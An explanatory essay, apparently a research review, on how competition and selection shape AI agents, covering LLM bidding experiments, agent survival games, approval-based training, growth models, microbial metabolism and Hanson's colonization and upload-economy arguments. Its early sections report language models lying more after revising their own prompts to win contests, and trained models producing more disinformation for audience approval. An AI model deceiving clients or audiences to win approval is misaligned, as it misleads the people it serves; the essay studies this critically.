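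After a contest, one bidder learns the result, reflects on it and rewrites its own instructions once. When the prompts did not mention deception, the rewrite raised GPT-5's win rate from 6 to 48 per cent and the share of its turns that contained a falsehood from 64 to 78 per cent. The other five models also won more often and lied in more of their turns.

The evidence that the extra lies caused the wins is weaker. Before any revision, the models lied in 84 to 94 per cent of contests but won at most a tenth of them. The revising bidder also received feedback from the client, which could have helped it win by honest means. The initial win rates are also puzzling, because the two bidders' rates add up to no more than about a fifth even though the client was told to name a winner every time.

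In a smaller test, Ying and colleagues advised some bidders not to lie. Gemini 2.5 Pro then won every contest, but the auditor still found more than five false claims per contest. These bidders were not honest, so their success is poor evidence of how well honest bidders would do.

Ying and colleagues also found that instructions written after one contest worked better in unfamiliar contests if they encouraged deception. This is unsurprising if clients cannot check anything, because a bidder can tell any client what they want to hear. Real clients may check references or refuse to hire a liar again, but the bidders in this experiment had no reputation to lose.

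The paper describes deception as evolutionarily stable, meaning that if nearly all agents deceive, a few honest ones cannot spread. Testing this would require a population in which successful strategies multiply, but the experiment had only one bidder revise its instructions once.

### Cooperation and the cost of staying alive

In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, Pasichnyk (2026) studied how the difficulty of survival affects cooperation. The title refers to a psychological law that performance is best under moderate stress. Sixteen agents, all running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, move around a grid, where they can gather food, trade with one another or attack. Each agent uses up a certain amount of food every turn and dies if it runs out.

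| Food each agent pays per turn | Trades | Attacks | Turns played |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (two runs) | 11 and 12 | 76 and 85 | 60 |
| 4 | 12 | 63 | 60 |
| 5 | 29 | 61 | 60 |
| 6 | 16 | 39 | 58 |
| 7 | 8 | 19 | 20 |

The number of trades peaked at a medium cost of survival. It fell at the highest cost mostly because the agents died early and the game lasted only 20 turns. They made 0.4 trades per turn in that game, compared with about 0.5 at the peak and 0.2 at the lowest cost, and trades made up a larger share of their actions than in any other game in the table. The peak of 29 trades comes from a single run and could easily be chance, since runs of an earlier version of the game at the table's lowest cost produced anywhere from 0 to 37 trades.

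These games involve no selection across generations, self-revision, or training. Some agents die, but the survivors pass nothing on to the next game. In another game, agents could reproduce, and their offspring inherited a mixture of the parents' attributes. No agent attacked another in that game, but there were only three births, and the rules differed from those of the other games in several other ways.

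In *The Energy Society* (2026), thinking uses up an agent's token budget, and agents that run out stop operating. When the agents competed, they sometimes gave one another self-serving advice.

### Training for an audience's approval

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) changed the models themselves, training two small ones, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people chose between them. The experimenters then trained the model on the more popular message. In a second method, they also trained it to predict what the audience thought of both. This training resembles selection in that it keeps the popular messages and discards the rest, but it does not select among competing agents.

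The trained models usually won more approval, and their messages usually became more harmful, despite instructions to stay truthful. The table gives the percentage of messages that GPT-4o judged harmful, before and after training by the second method.

| Type of harm | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales claims | 0.9 → 1.3 | 2.3 → 2.6 |
| Populist rhetoric in election messages | 26.7 → 29.9 | 23.0 → 25.0 |
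| Disinformation in election messages | 5.7 → 7.2 | 5.1 → 6.4 |
| Social media posts encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.6 → 1.9 | 1.0 → 1.4 |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7 → 4.8 | 7.8 → 5.5 |

Most of these changes are small in absolute terms. The most striking figure in the paper's abstract, a 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation, is an increase from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of Qwen's social media posts. Llama's posts became more truthful. The abstract also pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3 per cent raised deceptive marketing by only 5.7 per cent.

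El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and similar facts instead of personal biographies. Populism still increased by an average of 19 per cent, and misleading sales claims by 18 per cent. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

The sales pitches show how approval and falsehood can be correlated. One trained model described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. The simulated customers had not asked for false claims, but they could not check the detail. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons.

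Developers can restrict this kind of training. When El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model on election messages, the company's system rejected the job. They found no comparable barrier for sales or social media.

### From small markets to the long run

The arithmetic market is good evidence that selection can change how AI agents behave without any agent wanting or noticing the change, but much weaker evidence about how far such a change would go. At the end of the runs with fines, the average agent was earning about 70 units a round, so few agents were still going bankrupt and selection was weak. Under the token charge, the average agent was still losing about 60 units a round, so selection would probably have continued. Extending either trend over centuries would be a mistake, because selection slows when most agents can survive or when useful variation runs out.

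The three experiments that applied selection to a population each kept its size fixed, at 12 agents in Vallinder and Hughes, 20 in Pilgrim and colleagues, and 512 in Willis and colleagues. No agent could use its profits to buy computers and run more copies of itself, so the experiments do not test whether a lineage that reinvests more would come to own most of the world's resources.

Changes to a prompt are also easy to undo. Anyone could have restored the original arithmetic agents by pasting in the first prompt, because the model's weights never changed. Training changes a model more deeply than a prompt does, but El and Zou's models could not train themselves or stop anyone from going back to the earlier version. A population that owned its hardware, or that served an army afraid of falling behind, would be much harder to reset.

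Several of the experiments use language models in place of people. When *Evolving Deception* checked this substitution in 50 contests, human experts agreed with the simulated client's choice 96 per cent of the time. But *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) reports that a model reproduced the early decline and later levelling-off of cooperation in human groups, but not how much individuals differ. Because selection acts on differences between individuals, a simulation that gets average behaviour right could still be wrong about which agents buyers would reward, especially if a few careful buyers do most of the checking.

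More realistic markets would charge for both tokens and errors and make it costly for buyers to check the work. Pilgrim and colleagues suggest trying mixed incentives. Competing developers could also be allowed to retrain their agents when they noticed a problem. This could test whether developers would correct harmful behaviour or tolerate it to keep up with their rivals, the main point on which Hendrycks and Boudry disagree.

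## Efficiency, effort and speed when resources are abundant

In the arithmetic market that charged for tokens, agents had to economise or go bankrupt. If computers and energy were plentiful, agents would not have to economise, and one might expect them to work less and waste more without being penalised.

Abundance here means that growth depends on the agents' own speed and effort, not on the supply of resources. For example, a lineage with a few thousand machines and a whole solar system to itself has far more sunlight than it can use, but it grows only as fast as its machines can build more machines. Wasting sunlight doesn't slow its growth, but if it stops building for a while, a lineage that keeps building will outgrow it.

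### A model of growth

A lineage's growth rate, g, depends on how much its agents work, how fast they work and how much they get out of what they use:

`g = w u y − d`

Effort, w, is the share of an agent's time and resources spent gaining more resources or making copies. Speed, u, is the amount of resources an agent can process in a year at full effort. Efficiency, y, is the number of new agents an agent makes from each unit of resources. The loss rate, d, is the share of agents that break down each year.

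Suppose agent A is fast and wasteful, with a speed of 10 and an efficiency of 0.3. It might try ten solutions to every problem at once and keep the first that works. Agent B tries them one at a time and has a speed of 4 and an efficiency of 0.6. Both have a loss rate of 0.3.

| Agent | Effort | New agents per agent per year | Growth after losses | Resources per new agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
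| B | 1 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| A, working less | 0.8 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 3.3 |

At full effort, A makes 3 new agents a year and B makes 2.4. A uses twice as many resources as B for each new agent, but this doesn't slow its growth while resources are plentiful. If A starts as 1 per cent of the population, it will reach half in less than eight years.

A is also fast enough to cut its effort to 0.8 and still keep pace with B. But some copies of A may keep working at full effort, and they will outgrow the copies that cut back exactly as fast as they outgrow B. A lineage may therefore face its strongest competition from its own harder-working copies.

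Efficiency still matters when resources are abundant, because effort, speed and efficiency multiply to give the rate at which an agent makes new agents. A version of A with the same speed but an efficiency of 0.33 would make 3.3 new agents a year and displace the original. A less efficient agent can win only if it is fast enough to make up for the waste. Halving efficiency is worthwhile if it more than doubles speed, and A is two and a half times as fast as B.

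### Fast and thrifty cells

Living cells face a similar trade-off. They carry usable energy in a molecule called ATP, which they can make from sugar in two ways. Respiration uses oxygen to break the sugar down completely. Fermentation breaks it down only partly and leaves alcohol or acid behind. In baker's yeast, respiration yields about 18 ATP molecules per glucose molecule and fermentation yields 2 (Pfeiffer and Morley, 2014, *An evolutionary perspective on the Crabtree effect*).

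Baker's yeast ferments sugar when sugar is plentiful, even if it has enough oxygen to respire. Respiration takes up a lot of enzymes and membrane space, which limits how fast a cell can respire sugar. Above about 150 milligrams of glucose per litre, the yeast starts to ferment the surplus. This gives it ATP faster but uses sugar less efficiently. A gram of sugar produces about half a gram of yeast when sugar is scarce, but less than a fifth of a gram once fermentation sets in.

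Part of the trade-off between speed and efficiency comes from physics. If a chemical reaction captured all the available energy, none would be left to drive the reaction, and it would stop. *The complex relationship between microbial growth rate and yield* compares fast-growing microbes to hot rods, which get fewer miles to the gallon than slower cars.

In *Cooperation and competition in the evolution of ATP-producing pathways* (2001), Pfeiffer, Schuster and Bonhoeffer used simulations and biochemical data and found that when cells share their food, those that make ATP quickly but wastefully can gain an advantage over more efficient ones. Efficiency is then a form of cooperation, because any cell can eat the food that an efficient cell saves.

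*The evolution of groups of cooperating bacteria* (Kreft and Bonhoeffer, 2005) gives figures from a later model of this kind. Respiration yields 32 molecules of ATP per glucose. Fermentation yields 2 but can consume glucose 100 times as fast, so at top speed a fermenting cell makes 200 molecules of ATP in the time a respiring cell makes 32. Kreft and Bonhoeffer also mention a real bacterium, *Holophaga foetida*, that can double its growth rate by halving its yield, which requires consuming food four times as fast.

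Some biologists think yeasts ferment for another reason, to defend ripe fruit. Alcohol poisons many other microbes, and the yeast can consume it once the sugar has gone. Pfeiffer and Morley doubt that this is the main explanation. They know of no case in which yeasts kept without competitors have stopped fermenting, and yeasts begin to make alcohol even when there is too little sugar to produce toxic levels. They concede that their own explanation also lacked direct evidence in yeast.

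The trade-off between speed and efficiency is common but not universal. *Metabolism at Evolutionary Optimal States* reports that yeasts which evolved to grow faster during long periods of continuous culture produced less biomass from their food. But *An integrative approach to understanding microbial diversity* notes that other studies have not found a trade-off between rate and yield. A badly designed organism or machine can often become both faster and more efficient. The two goals conflict only once the easy improvements have run out, so the trade-off matters more later in a long competition than in its early years.

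### Separate and shared supplies

B makes twice as many agents as its competitor from the same resources, but whether scarcity favours B depends on who gets to use the resources it saves.

Suppose there are 1,000 units of resources, with no more to come, and each lineage starts with one agent. In one case, each lineage has 500 units that nobody else can touch. In the other, both draw on the whole stock until it runs out. Leaving losses aside, the final numbers are:

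| Supply | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, 500 units each | 151 | 301 | 452 |
| Shared, 1,000 units | 259 | 85 | 344 |

With separate supplies, B ends up with twice as many agents as A. B takes longer to get there, but A cannot consume B's supply in the meantime. With a shared supply, A consumes 86 per cent of the stock in under two years and ends up with three times as many agents as B. Together, the two lineages end up with about a quarter fewer agents than they would with separate supplies.

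The result is similar if each lineage has a steady private income of R units a year. Its population settles at R × y / d, the level at which new agents just replace the ones it loses. Speed does not appear in this formula. With 30 units a year, A can sustain 30 agents and B can sustain 60.

Bachmann, Fischlechner and colleagues (2013), in *Availability of public goods shapes the evolution of competing metabolic strategies*, gave bacteria private supplies of this kind. They grew *Lactococcus lactis*, a bacterium used to make cheese, in tiny droplets of water suspended in oil. Each droplet started with a single cell, whose descendants multiplied on the food inside. The researchers then merged the droplets, diluted the mixture and put single cells into new droplets. The more descendants a cell produced from its food, the more droplets they started in the next round, however slowly they grew.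 The strains that evolved produced more biomass from the same food but grew more slowly.

The method works partly because the small droplets generally hold no more than 100 cells, so a wasteful mutant is unlikely to arise and take food from its neighbours (Bachmann, Bruggeman and colleagues, 2016, *Public goods and metabolic strategies*). In a doctoral thesis, Govindaraju (2025) reports that baker's yeast selected in droplets also evolved to produce more cells and more biomass from glucose.

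*Escherichia coli* responded differently. In *Selection for Cell Yield Does Not Reduce Overflow Metabolism in Escherichia coli*, Rabbers, Gottstein and colleagues (2021) put it through 53 rounds of selection in droplets. The strain they studied in detail still turned as much of its glucose into acetate, a waste product, as its ancestor had, although they had expected it to become less wasteful. But its cells were 11 per cent smaller, so the same food made more of them, and it grew 39 per cent faster on glucose. Part of the improvement came from repairing a genetic defect inherited from the ancestor.

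Rabbers and colleagues point out that *E. coli* can eat its own acetate after the glucose has gone, while *L. lactis* cannot eat its waste. In a private droplet, no other lineage can eat the acetate first, so producing it wastes much less than it seems. The experiment also shows that a private food supply favors lineages that produce more descendants per unit of food, however they do it. A lineage of AI agents with a fixed supply of computers might multiply by making each agent smaller, even if the smaller agents wasted just as much.

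A private supply of resources can also fail to protect thrift within a lineage. Kreft and Bonhoeffer describe clusters of thrifty bacteria in which the descendants of a fast, wasteful mutant spread by eating what their neighbours save. The thrifty type can survive in the long run only if clusters occasionally break up into single cells that start new clusters, because a thrifty founder then has no wasteful neighbours. A lineage of AI agents that owned its own data centres would have the same problem if its copies competed for the machines inside. The lineage could solve this by deciding centrally which copies to run, as Shulman's superorganisms would.

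Shared scarcity does not always favour the fastest type either. In a chemostat, fresh food flows steadily into a vessel while some of the culture flows out. Bachmann, Bruggeman and colleagues explain that the winner there is the type that can keep up with the outflow on the lowest concentration of food, even if it uses that food inefficiently. The equivalent AI agent might be one that can use odd seconds of idle processor time. In *Resource competition and social conflict in experimental populations of yeast*, fast, wasteful strains and thrifty ones sometimes coexisted and sometimes excluded one another, depending on how the environment varied in space and time.

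**Prices.** A market can make a shared supply work more like a private one. Suppose agents have to buy their resources, and let p be the price of a unit, measured in the number of new agents that the same money would pay for. Growth is then:

`g = w u (y − p) − d`

At a price of 0.1, A and B grow equally fast. At 0.2, B makes 1.6 new agents a year and A makes only 1. At 0.3, A spends everything it earns on resources and cannot grow. A price favours efficiency because an agent that uses more has to pay more, but somebody has to own the resources and be able to refuse agents that don't pay. Under abundance, the price would be close to zero.

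### r/K selection and maximum power

Ecologists have tried to turn such contrasts into general rules. In 1967 Robert MacArthur and Edward O. Wilson introduced the terms r-selection and K-selection, after two symbols in a standard equation for population growth:

`dN/dt = r N (1 − N/K)`

Here N is the size of the population, r is its growth rate when there is plenty of room, and K is the number of individuals the environment can support. Selection should favour a high r, like A's, in an empty habitat and efficient use of resources, like B's, in a crowded one.

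Later ecologists used the idea to sort whole species into fast-breeding and slow-breeding types. Critics objected that the traits assigned to a type, such as small size and early breeding, often don't occur together, and that the risk of dying at different ages explains breeding patterns better. The shared stock of 1,000 units illustrates another weakness, which is that crowding favours thrift only if thrifty individuals can keep what they save.

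Alfred Lotka proposed in 1922 that natural selection tends to increase the total flow of energy through living things, as long as some usable energy remains untapped. This became known as the maximum power principle. In 1955 Howard Odum and Richard Pinkerton argued that systems producing the most power must work at an intermediate efficiency. If speed falls linearly as efficiency, y, rises, and reaches zero when efficiency is perfect, then useful output is proportional to y(1 − y), which is greatest when half the energy is wasted. At an efficiency of either 10 or 90 per cent, output is 36 per cent of the maximum.

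Lotka's proposal applies only when there is untapped energy, so it is mainly a claim about abundance, and it agrees with the growth model in that case. It is much more doubtful as a general law of evolution. Critics object that energy is only one of many things that can limit growth. A plant short of phosphorus, for example, gains little from more sunlight. The droplet experiments are also a counterexample of sorts, because selection in them favoured *L. lactis* strains that grew more slowly.

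### The race for unclaimed stars

Unclaimed stars would be an enormous shared supply. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models colonists spreading outwards through space. They land at what he calls oases, such as stars, build up a colony, and then launch seeds, which are craft carrying what is needed to start the next colony. Nobody can enforce a claim to an oasis that nobody has reached, so it goes to whoever arrives first.

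If colonists differ in their values and pass them on, the ones at the front will eventually all be descendants of those who moved fastest, because everyone else will have fallen behind. Hanson works out how such colonists would behave. Let R be the resources a colony has when it launches its seeds, C the cost of each seed, and A the number of seeds it has to launch for one to survive the journey. The average number of new colonies it founds is:

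`R / (C × A)`

At the very front, the average number of surviving seeds per colony has to be 1. If it were 2, some colonists could launch earlier or send their seeds farther, lose more of them on the way, and still keep up their numbers while pulling ahead of the rest. Others would have to do the same or fall behind, until no surplus was left to convert into speed. A colony rich enough to launch a million seeds would then lose all but one of them, on average.

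Colonists would also spend heavily on making their seeds tough. If the danger is the same along the whole route, a seed that is twice as hard to destroy is as likely to survive the whole journey as a plain seed is to survive half of it. If one in a trillion plain seeds survives the journey, one in a million tougher seeds would. A colony would therefore spend up to a million times as many resources on each tougher seed.

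Under Hanson's assumptions, colonists stay to build more seeds while their colony is growing fast, and leave only once local growth slows. He infers that people who wanted their descendants to win the colonization race would not leave the solar system in earnest until economic growth had begun to slow. Colonists would also be extremely patient about any investment whose returns kept up with the colonization front.

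A lineage that spends resources on leisure dwindles at the front. Suppose one lineage there spends a tenth of each colony's resources on music and otherwise does what its rivals do. It launches a tenth fewer seeds, so each colony founds an average of 0.9 new ones instead of one. After 50 generations, the lineage has about 0.5% of its original number of colonies at the front.

An agent with a tenth less to spend than its rivals could keep up its numbers by waiting a little longer before each launch. If its resources were growing by 5 per cent a year, it would need about two more years to make up the difference. With 200 years between generations, it would spread only about 1 per cent more slowly than its rivals. But after 100,000 years it would be reaching the stars about a thousand years after them, and would find the best ones taken.

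Hanson's *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) describes how our descendants would live in a million years at the frontier of interstellar colonization. Colonies grow as fast as they can and ignore what becomes of their star after they have sent out seeds to start new colonies. The colonists devote little to luxuries, and their lives are as hard as those of wild animals or of most people before modern times. Hanson adds that they could still find happiness and nobility, and would regard the hardship as normal.

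They live like this even though the wave as a whole has a nearly endless supply of fresh stars ahead. Each colony runs short of the resources it can use quickly. The hardship comes from the race, because any colony that keeps some of its resources back for comfort will fall behind.

### Behind the frontier

Most of the colonised universe would eventually lie far behind the front, so most of its inhabitants might live there too. Hanson's two papers differ on what conditions there would be like.

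In Hanson's 1998 paper, few colonists settle behind the front of the colonization wave. Those who fall behind still have the values that won the race, so they hurry to catch up. Hanson compares the wave to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks. It uses up the resources that support rapid growth and leaves those that take a long time to exploit, perhaps including most starlight.

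In the 2008 chapter, Hanson thinks it likely that a few colonists would stay behind for good. A lineage could leave a tiny part of its resources at some stars and still stay near the front for a long time, because competition selects against this only weakly. Those settlers could then fill the region around them. Hanson also assumes that even a moderately developed colony can defend itself with far fewer resources than it would take to conquer it, so the settlers would keep what they had.

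For anyone who values leisure, the most hopeful part of Hanson's account is life behind the frontier. The owners of each star would have its resources to themselves, and could use them slowly and well or spend them on art. What they valued would depend largely on accidents in how the frontier colonists had passed on their habits, since the race would not have selected for any particular way of settling down. But the settlers would still descend from the winners of the race, and would inherit only the resources those winners had left, which might not be much.

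Slower colonists might also follow the first wave and use the resources it passed over. Hanson says in the 1998 paper that he has not examined this possibility carefully. If a second wave started from the same place and moved at less than 79 per cent of the first wave's speed, it would have reached less than half as much space.

### What Hanson's result depends on

Both papers assume that nobody owns unclaimed stars and that no authority controls the colonists. Hanson thinks coordination would have to come early, while the home region is still growing and improving its technology, because it can then send richer and better-equipped forces after anyone who breaks the rules. Once its growth slows, it can no longer catch colonists who are far enough away and moving fast enough.

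He also assumes that technology has stopped improving and is available to everyone. This is plausible after a million years of research but not at the start. If ships kept getting better, colonists who left late could overtake those who left early, and a society that spent time on research first might do better than one that rushed to launch.

The distance between stops also matters. Hanson assumes that seeds cannot reliably cross a million light-years in one voyage, so colonists have to stop many times, and selection acts at every stop. *Space races* instead considers long-range settlement, with few generations between the first launch and the last landing. Selection would then have little time to act, and the values of the people who launched the first ships would matter much more.

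Finally, conquering a developed star must not be worthwhile. If conquest took few resources, the colonists at the front would have to spend part of their resources on defence, and those behind them might lose their stars. Hanson does not model this case. His mathematics also relies on simplifications such as evenly spaced oases with a single kind of resource.

In his 2008 chapter, Hanson gives at least a 5 per cent chance that his assumptions will fit at least 5 per cent of our descendants in a million years. He says he is neither recommending this future nor warning against it. His papers make a good case that abundant resources would not ease competition in a race for unclaimed territory, but they are much weaker evidence that such a race will happen.

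### Leisure under plenty

If resources were abundant, agents would have plenty of room for things other than work, unlike in Bostrom's all-work-and-no-fun scenario, where competition leaves them none. With a loss rate of 0.3, agent A needs an effort of only 0.1 to keep its numbers steady. As long as nobody robbed it, it could spend the other nine-tenths of its time and resources on music and conversation and never die out.

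Some leisure might even help an agent grow. An agent that takes a fifth of its time off outgrows one that never stops if it works more than 25 per cent faster the remaining time. Selection would preserve leisure that improves output this way, but not leisure that leaves the agent no better at its job, such as an afternoon spent listening to music.

Leisure can be safer when there is no room left to grow. Suppose two lineages of type A each own a permanent supply of 30 units of resources a year, and one uses half of its supply for music. The musical lineage sustains 15 agents and its rival sustains 30. Unless the rival can buy or seize some of the musical lineage's supply, that lineage will still have a third of all the agents in a thousand years, because the rival has nothing else to expand into.

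When resources are abundant, the rival always has room to expand. If 99 per cent of A's agents work four-fifths of the time and the other 1 per cent work all the time, the hard workers make up half the population after less than eight years and 99 per cent after about fifteen. By the time the agents with leisure lose their majority, their number has grown nearly ten-million-fold. They are not at risk of dying out, but their share of the population keeps falling while resources stay abundant.

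## Whether abundance would last

Economic growth raises agents' average income only while the economy grows faster than the population. A lineage that moves into a new solar system may have a million times as much energy as before, but if it also has a million times as many agents, each of them is no better off.

The worry is that copying would lead to a Malthusian condition, in which population has grown until average income barely covers the cost of existing. The name comes from Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population grows exponentially while the food supply grows only linearly, so poverty eventually stops population growth.

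### Why people are rich today

Bostrom attributes present-day wealth to an evolutionary disequilibrium, meaning that human desires do not fit current conditions. Most couples in rich countries have far fewer children than they could support, and people reproduce slowly even when they want large families. The world economy has therefore grown faster than the population for a long time.

Bostrom expects that people would eventually evolve a stronger desire for children or a dislike of birth control if technology and society stayed as they are. Culture could have the same effect sooner. The Hutterites, a religious group that rejects birth control, have averaged nine children per woman.

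Digital minds, which could copy themselves almost instantly, would not be held back in this way. Bostrom argues that a government could not promise every upload a minimum income while letting uploads copy freely. If its revenue started at a thousand times the cost of the scheme and doubled every year, while the number of uploads doubled every month, the money would run out in eleven months. He adds that incomes would fall to this level only if society placed no limits on reproduction.

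### Exponential copying in a finite space

If a billion agents doubled in number every year, after about 236 years there would be one for every atom in the observable universe, which contains roughly 10^80:

`10^9 × 2^t = 10^80, so t = 71 / log10(2) ≈ 236 years`

Any real agent would need far more than one atom. If each ran on half a kilogram of silicon, or about 10^25 atoms, the population would need all the atoms in the solar system after 76 years and all those in the observable universe after 153 years. By then, even colonists moving at the speed of light would have travelled only 153 light-years.

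A civilisation that expands in all directions at a constant speed controls a volume that grows as the cube of time. After t years, that volume is growing by a fraction 3/t a year, which is 3 per cent after a century and 0.3 per cent after a thousand years. Space per agent starts to shrink after 300 years if the population grows by 1 per cent a year, and after about four years if it doubles every year. Better technology only delays this. Agents that learned to live on a thousandth of the resources could double their population ten more times.

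The economist Bryan Caplan objected on the economics website Econlib (2009) that economies produce value, not matter. He argued that even if atoms are scarce, everyone could be the emperor of a simulated universe, so he asked why growth should ever stop.

Hanson replied in *Limits To Growth*, a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. The world economy doubles about every 15 years, and at that rate it would grow by a factor of 10^200 in ten thousand years. Our galaxy has about 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support the equivalent of 10^140 people at today's standard of living, or one person living 10^140 times as well.

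He finds the second possibility as absurd as the first. Suppose someone at subsistence level can either take today's average income for certain, or roll 69 ten-sided dice and get the fantastic income only if every die shows a one. If well-being rises with the square root of income, the person should roll the dice.

This conclusion assumes that well-being rises with the square root of income. If it rises with the logarithm instead, the fantastic income is only about a hundred times as big an improvement as today's average income, and the gamble is terrible. Caplan's simulated emperors are then less absurd than Hanson suggests. But they do not solve the population problem, because each emperor needs a computer to run on. As one reader of Caplan's post pointed out, people would still have to choose between running more minds and giving the existing ones better surroundings.

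### How copying lowers wages

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagines an upload who works as a contract lawyer. When someone offers to pay for a copy of her, she agrees if she expects the copy to earn enough for a life worth living. The copy already knows contract law, and it can borrow the money for its computer and repay the loan from its wages.

As long as lawyers earn more than this minimum, another copy is worth making. The copies compete with one another and with everyone else, so wages fall towards the lowest wage any capable upload will accept. A few willing uploads are enough to cause this, because their copies can fill the whole market. Most other lawyers lose their jobs, even though there are more lawyers than before.

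Total output still rises. Suppose an economy's output is 2,000 times the square root of the number of workers, so each new worker adds less than the one before. Workers receive half the output, and the owners of land, machines and other capital receive the rest. Running an upload costs 10 a year.

| | Before copying | After copying |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 100 | 10,000 |
| Total output | 20,000 | 200,000 |
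| Wage per worker | 100 | 10 |
| Total income of owners | 10,000 | 100,000 |

Copying stops at 10,000 workers because the wage then barely covers the cost of running a copy. Someone who worked and owned a hundredth of the capital would have earned 200 before the copying, and can now receive 1,000 without working. A worker with no capital now earns 10 instead of 100. That may not buy enough food, since running a computer may cost less than keeping a person alive.

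Hanson thinks the willingness to work for low wages would also spread, because the uploads that have it would make the most copies of themselves. But he expects uploads to still spend money on training, or on leisure that makes them more productive, so they would not become as poor as possible. Uploads that copied themselves just because they liked company would multiply at first but then lose out, because their copies would not earn enough.

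In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson describes an economy of uploaded minds, which he calls "ems", and assumes that it doubles every month. In a review on Econlib, Caplan calls this the book's craziest claim and expects planning rules and shortages of key resources to prevent such fast growth. Hanson answers in *Caplan on Age of Em* that farming and industry also had to overcome obstacles before they sped up growth.

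Slower growth might not keep the ems' wages above their costs. If factories could build only a few computers, renting one would be expensive, and most of what an em earned would go to the computer's owner.

### Who would stay rich

By 2011 Caplan and Hanson largely agreed about wages, and Caplan summed up their view on Econlib that year as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots". Julian Simon was an economist who argued that population growth makes people richer. In this view, wages fall to what it costs to keep a machine running, but people stay rich because they own the land, the capital and many of the machines.

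But many people own very little. ThinkProgress, in *Bryan Caplan's Case For Socialism*, points out that the slogan really means plenty for owners of capital and subsistence for workers. One of Caplan's readers added that land rents would soar, so people who owned no land might not be able to afford even housing. In 1994, Hanson advised people to spread their savings across many kinds of asset before wages fell. He also suggested that governments could tax uploads and give the money to those who had lost out.

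Rich owners would also have to keep their property. Caplan notes that ems would live through millennia in one human year. If each generation of ems had a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property, the chance per human year would be about 40 per cent. At that rate, owners would have less than a 1 per cent chance of keeping their property for ten years. Hanson replies that he offered only a reasonable hope that humans would keep their property, based on ems and humans relying on the same laws and banks. He adds that he can say little about what happens after the first year or two.

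To get his figure, Caplan assumes that the risk stays the same in every generation. The risk could fall if ems came to depend on secure property themselves, or rise if people had less and less to offer them. But even a small risk per generation adds up quickly when generations pass in days.

AI agents that companies own might never be rich in the first place. If a company keeps everything an agent earns and pays only for its computer and electricity, the agent lives at subsistence however prosperous the company is. Caplan doubts that this would matter for machines without mental states, which he compares to his toaster.

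### Comfort at subsistence

In another Econlib (2009) post, Caplan argues that subsistence could be quite pleasant. The average person might be able to afford only two children, but entertainment, art and science would keep getting cheaper relative to children. Anyone willing to have one fewer child could buy an enormous amount of fun. Most people would be poor only because they cared more about having children than people do now.

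An upload that earns 20 in an economy where a copy costs 10 to run could likewise pay for a second copy or spend half its income on itself. A reader of Caplan's 2011 post noted that any number of minds can enjoy the same book or virtual world once someone has made it. Such luxuries could remain available at much lower incomes than luxuries that each user has to pay for separately.

Caplan also argues that people who have few children can leave each of them more land and capital. Others would outnumber their descendants, but the family would not die out if it kept having enough children to replace itself. One reader doubted that the smaller families would keep this wealth, because the larger families would have far more votes and might decide that it was only fair to share it.

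Hanson had written that ems need not suffer hunger, pain or sickness. In 2016 Caplan asked why their creators would not use the threat of such suffering to make them work harder. Employers today rarely hurt their workers, but he thinks this is because workers can quit. Fear of execution motivated even Stalin's nuclear scientists. In another post on Econlib (2016), he added that employers could test dozens of copies to find out exactly what each mind can do, and could choose docile minds in the first place.

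Hanson replies that threats of pain seem to work only for routine physical labour, and that nobody motivates the world's most productive people this way. This is good evidence about creative work that people do freely, but weaker evidence about ems. An owner who can restart the same mind repeatedly could find out whether any threats work on it, and would have a reason to use any that did.

### The premises behind falling incomes

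In a 1994 essay, Hanson wrote that the upload population would explode only if enough uploads wanted to make copies, could afford to, and were allowed to.

Whoever controls the original can restrict copying. A company that keeps its model's weights secret decides how many copies run, until someone steals the weights or builds an equally good model. Hanson warns that if pirates stole a single copy of an upload, millions of copies might end up enslaved.

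Copying also continues only while somebody gains from making the next copy. In the economy in the table, competing lineages keep copying until there are 10,000 workers earning 10 each. A single lineage that controlled all the workers would stop at 2,500, when each earned 20, because another copy would lower the others' wages enough to reduce the lineage's total profit. Hanson expects some lineages to limit their numbers in this way to recover the cost of training. They could do so only until a rival trained similar workers.

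Owners may prefer a few rich copies to many poor ones. *Racing Toward the Spike* quotes Hanson as saying that an upload who limited its copying could make its few descendants very rich. He answers the broader objection by arguing that uploads with other preferences would soon make up most of the population.

That would not necessarily bring down the average income. Suppose a billion agents each receive 10 a year, just enough to survive, while a thousand owners each receive 10 million. The average is about 20, twice subsistence, although nearly every agent has only 10. For the average to fall to subsistence, the owners would have to lose their fortunes or divide them among many more descendants. Owners who consumed a larger share of their wealth than others did might slowly lose it to more patient investors.

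Finally, laws might limit the number of agents. Hanson considers bans on uploading or copying, but expects that without a world government or strong international agreements, some country would eventually allow both. In a multipolar future, such limits would therefore depend on whether the powers could enforce them on one another.

*Non-Malthusian Scenarios*, a reply to Hanson's 2009 posts, gives an initial list of six ways to avoid near-subsistence living and warns against treating any distant outcome as inevitable just because no exceptions come to mind. The calculation about atoms proves only that population cannot keep doubling forever. Laws, owners or the agents themselves might stop the growth long before poverty did.

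### Malthus and the historical record

The historian Bret Devereaux, in *On the Use and Abuse of Malthus* (ACOUP, 2025), accepts Malthus's logic but rejects his premises. Malthus wrote when Britain's population was starting to grow unusually fast, because fewer people were dying young and birth rates had not yet fallen. He assumed this growth was normal, but birth rates have fallen as societies have become richer and better educated. Devereaux expects world population to peak at about 10.5 billion later this century, and says farmers can already grow enough food for that many people.

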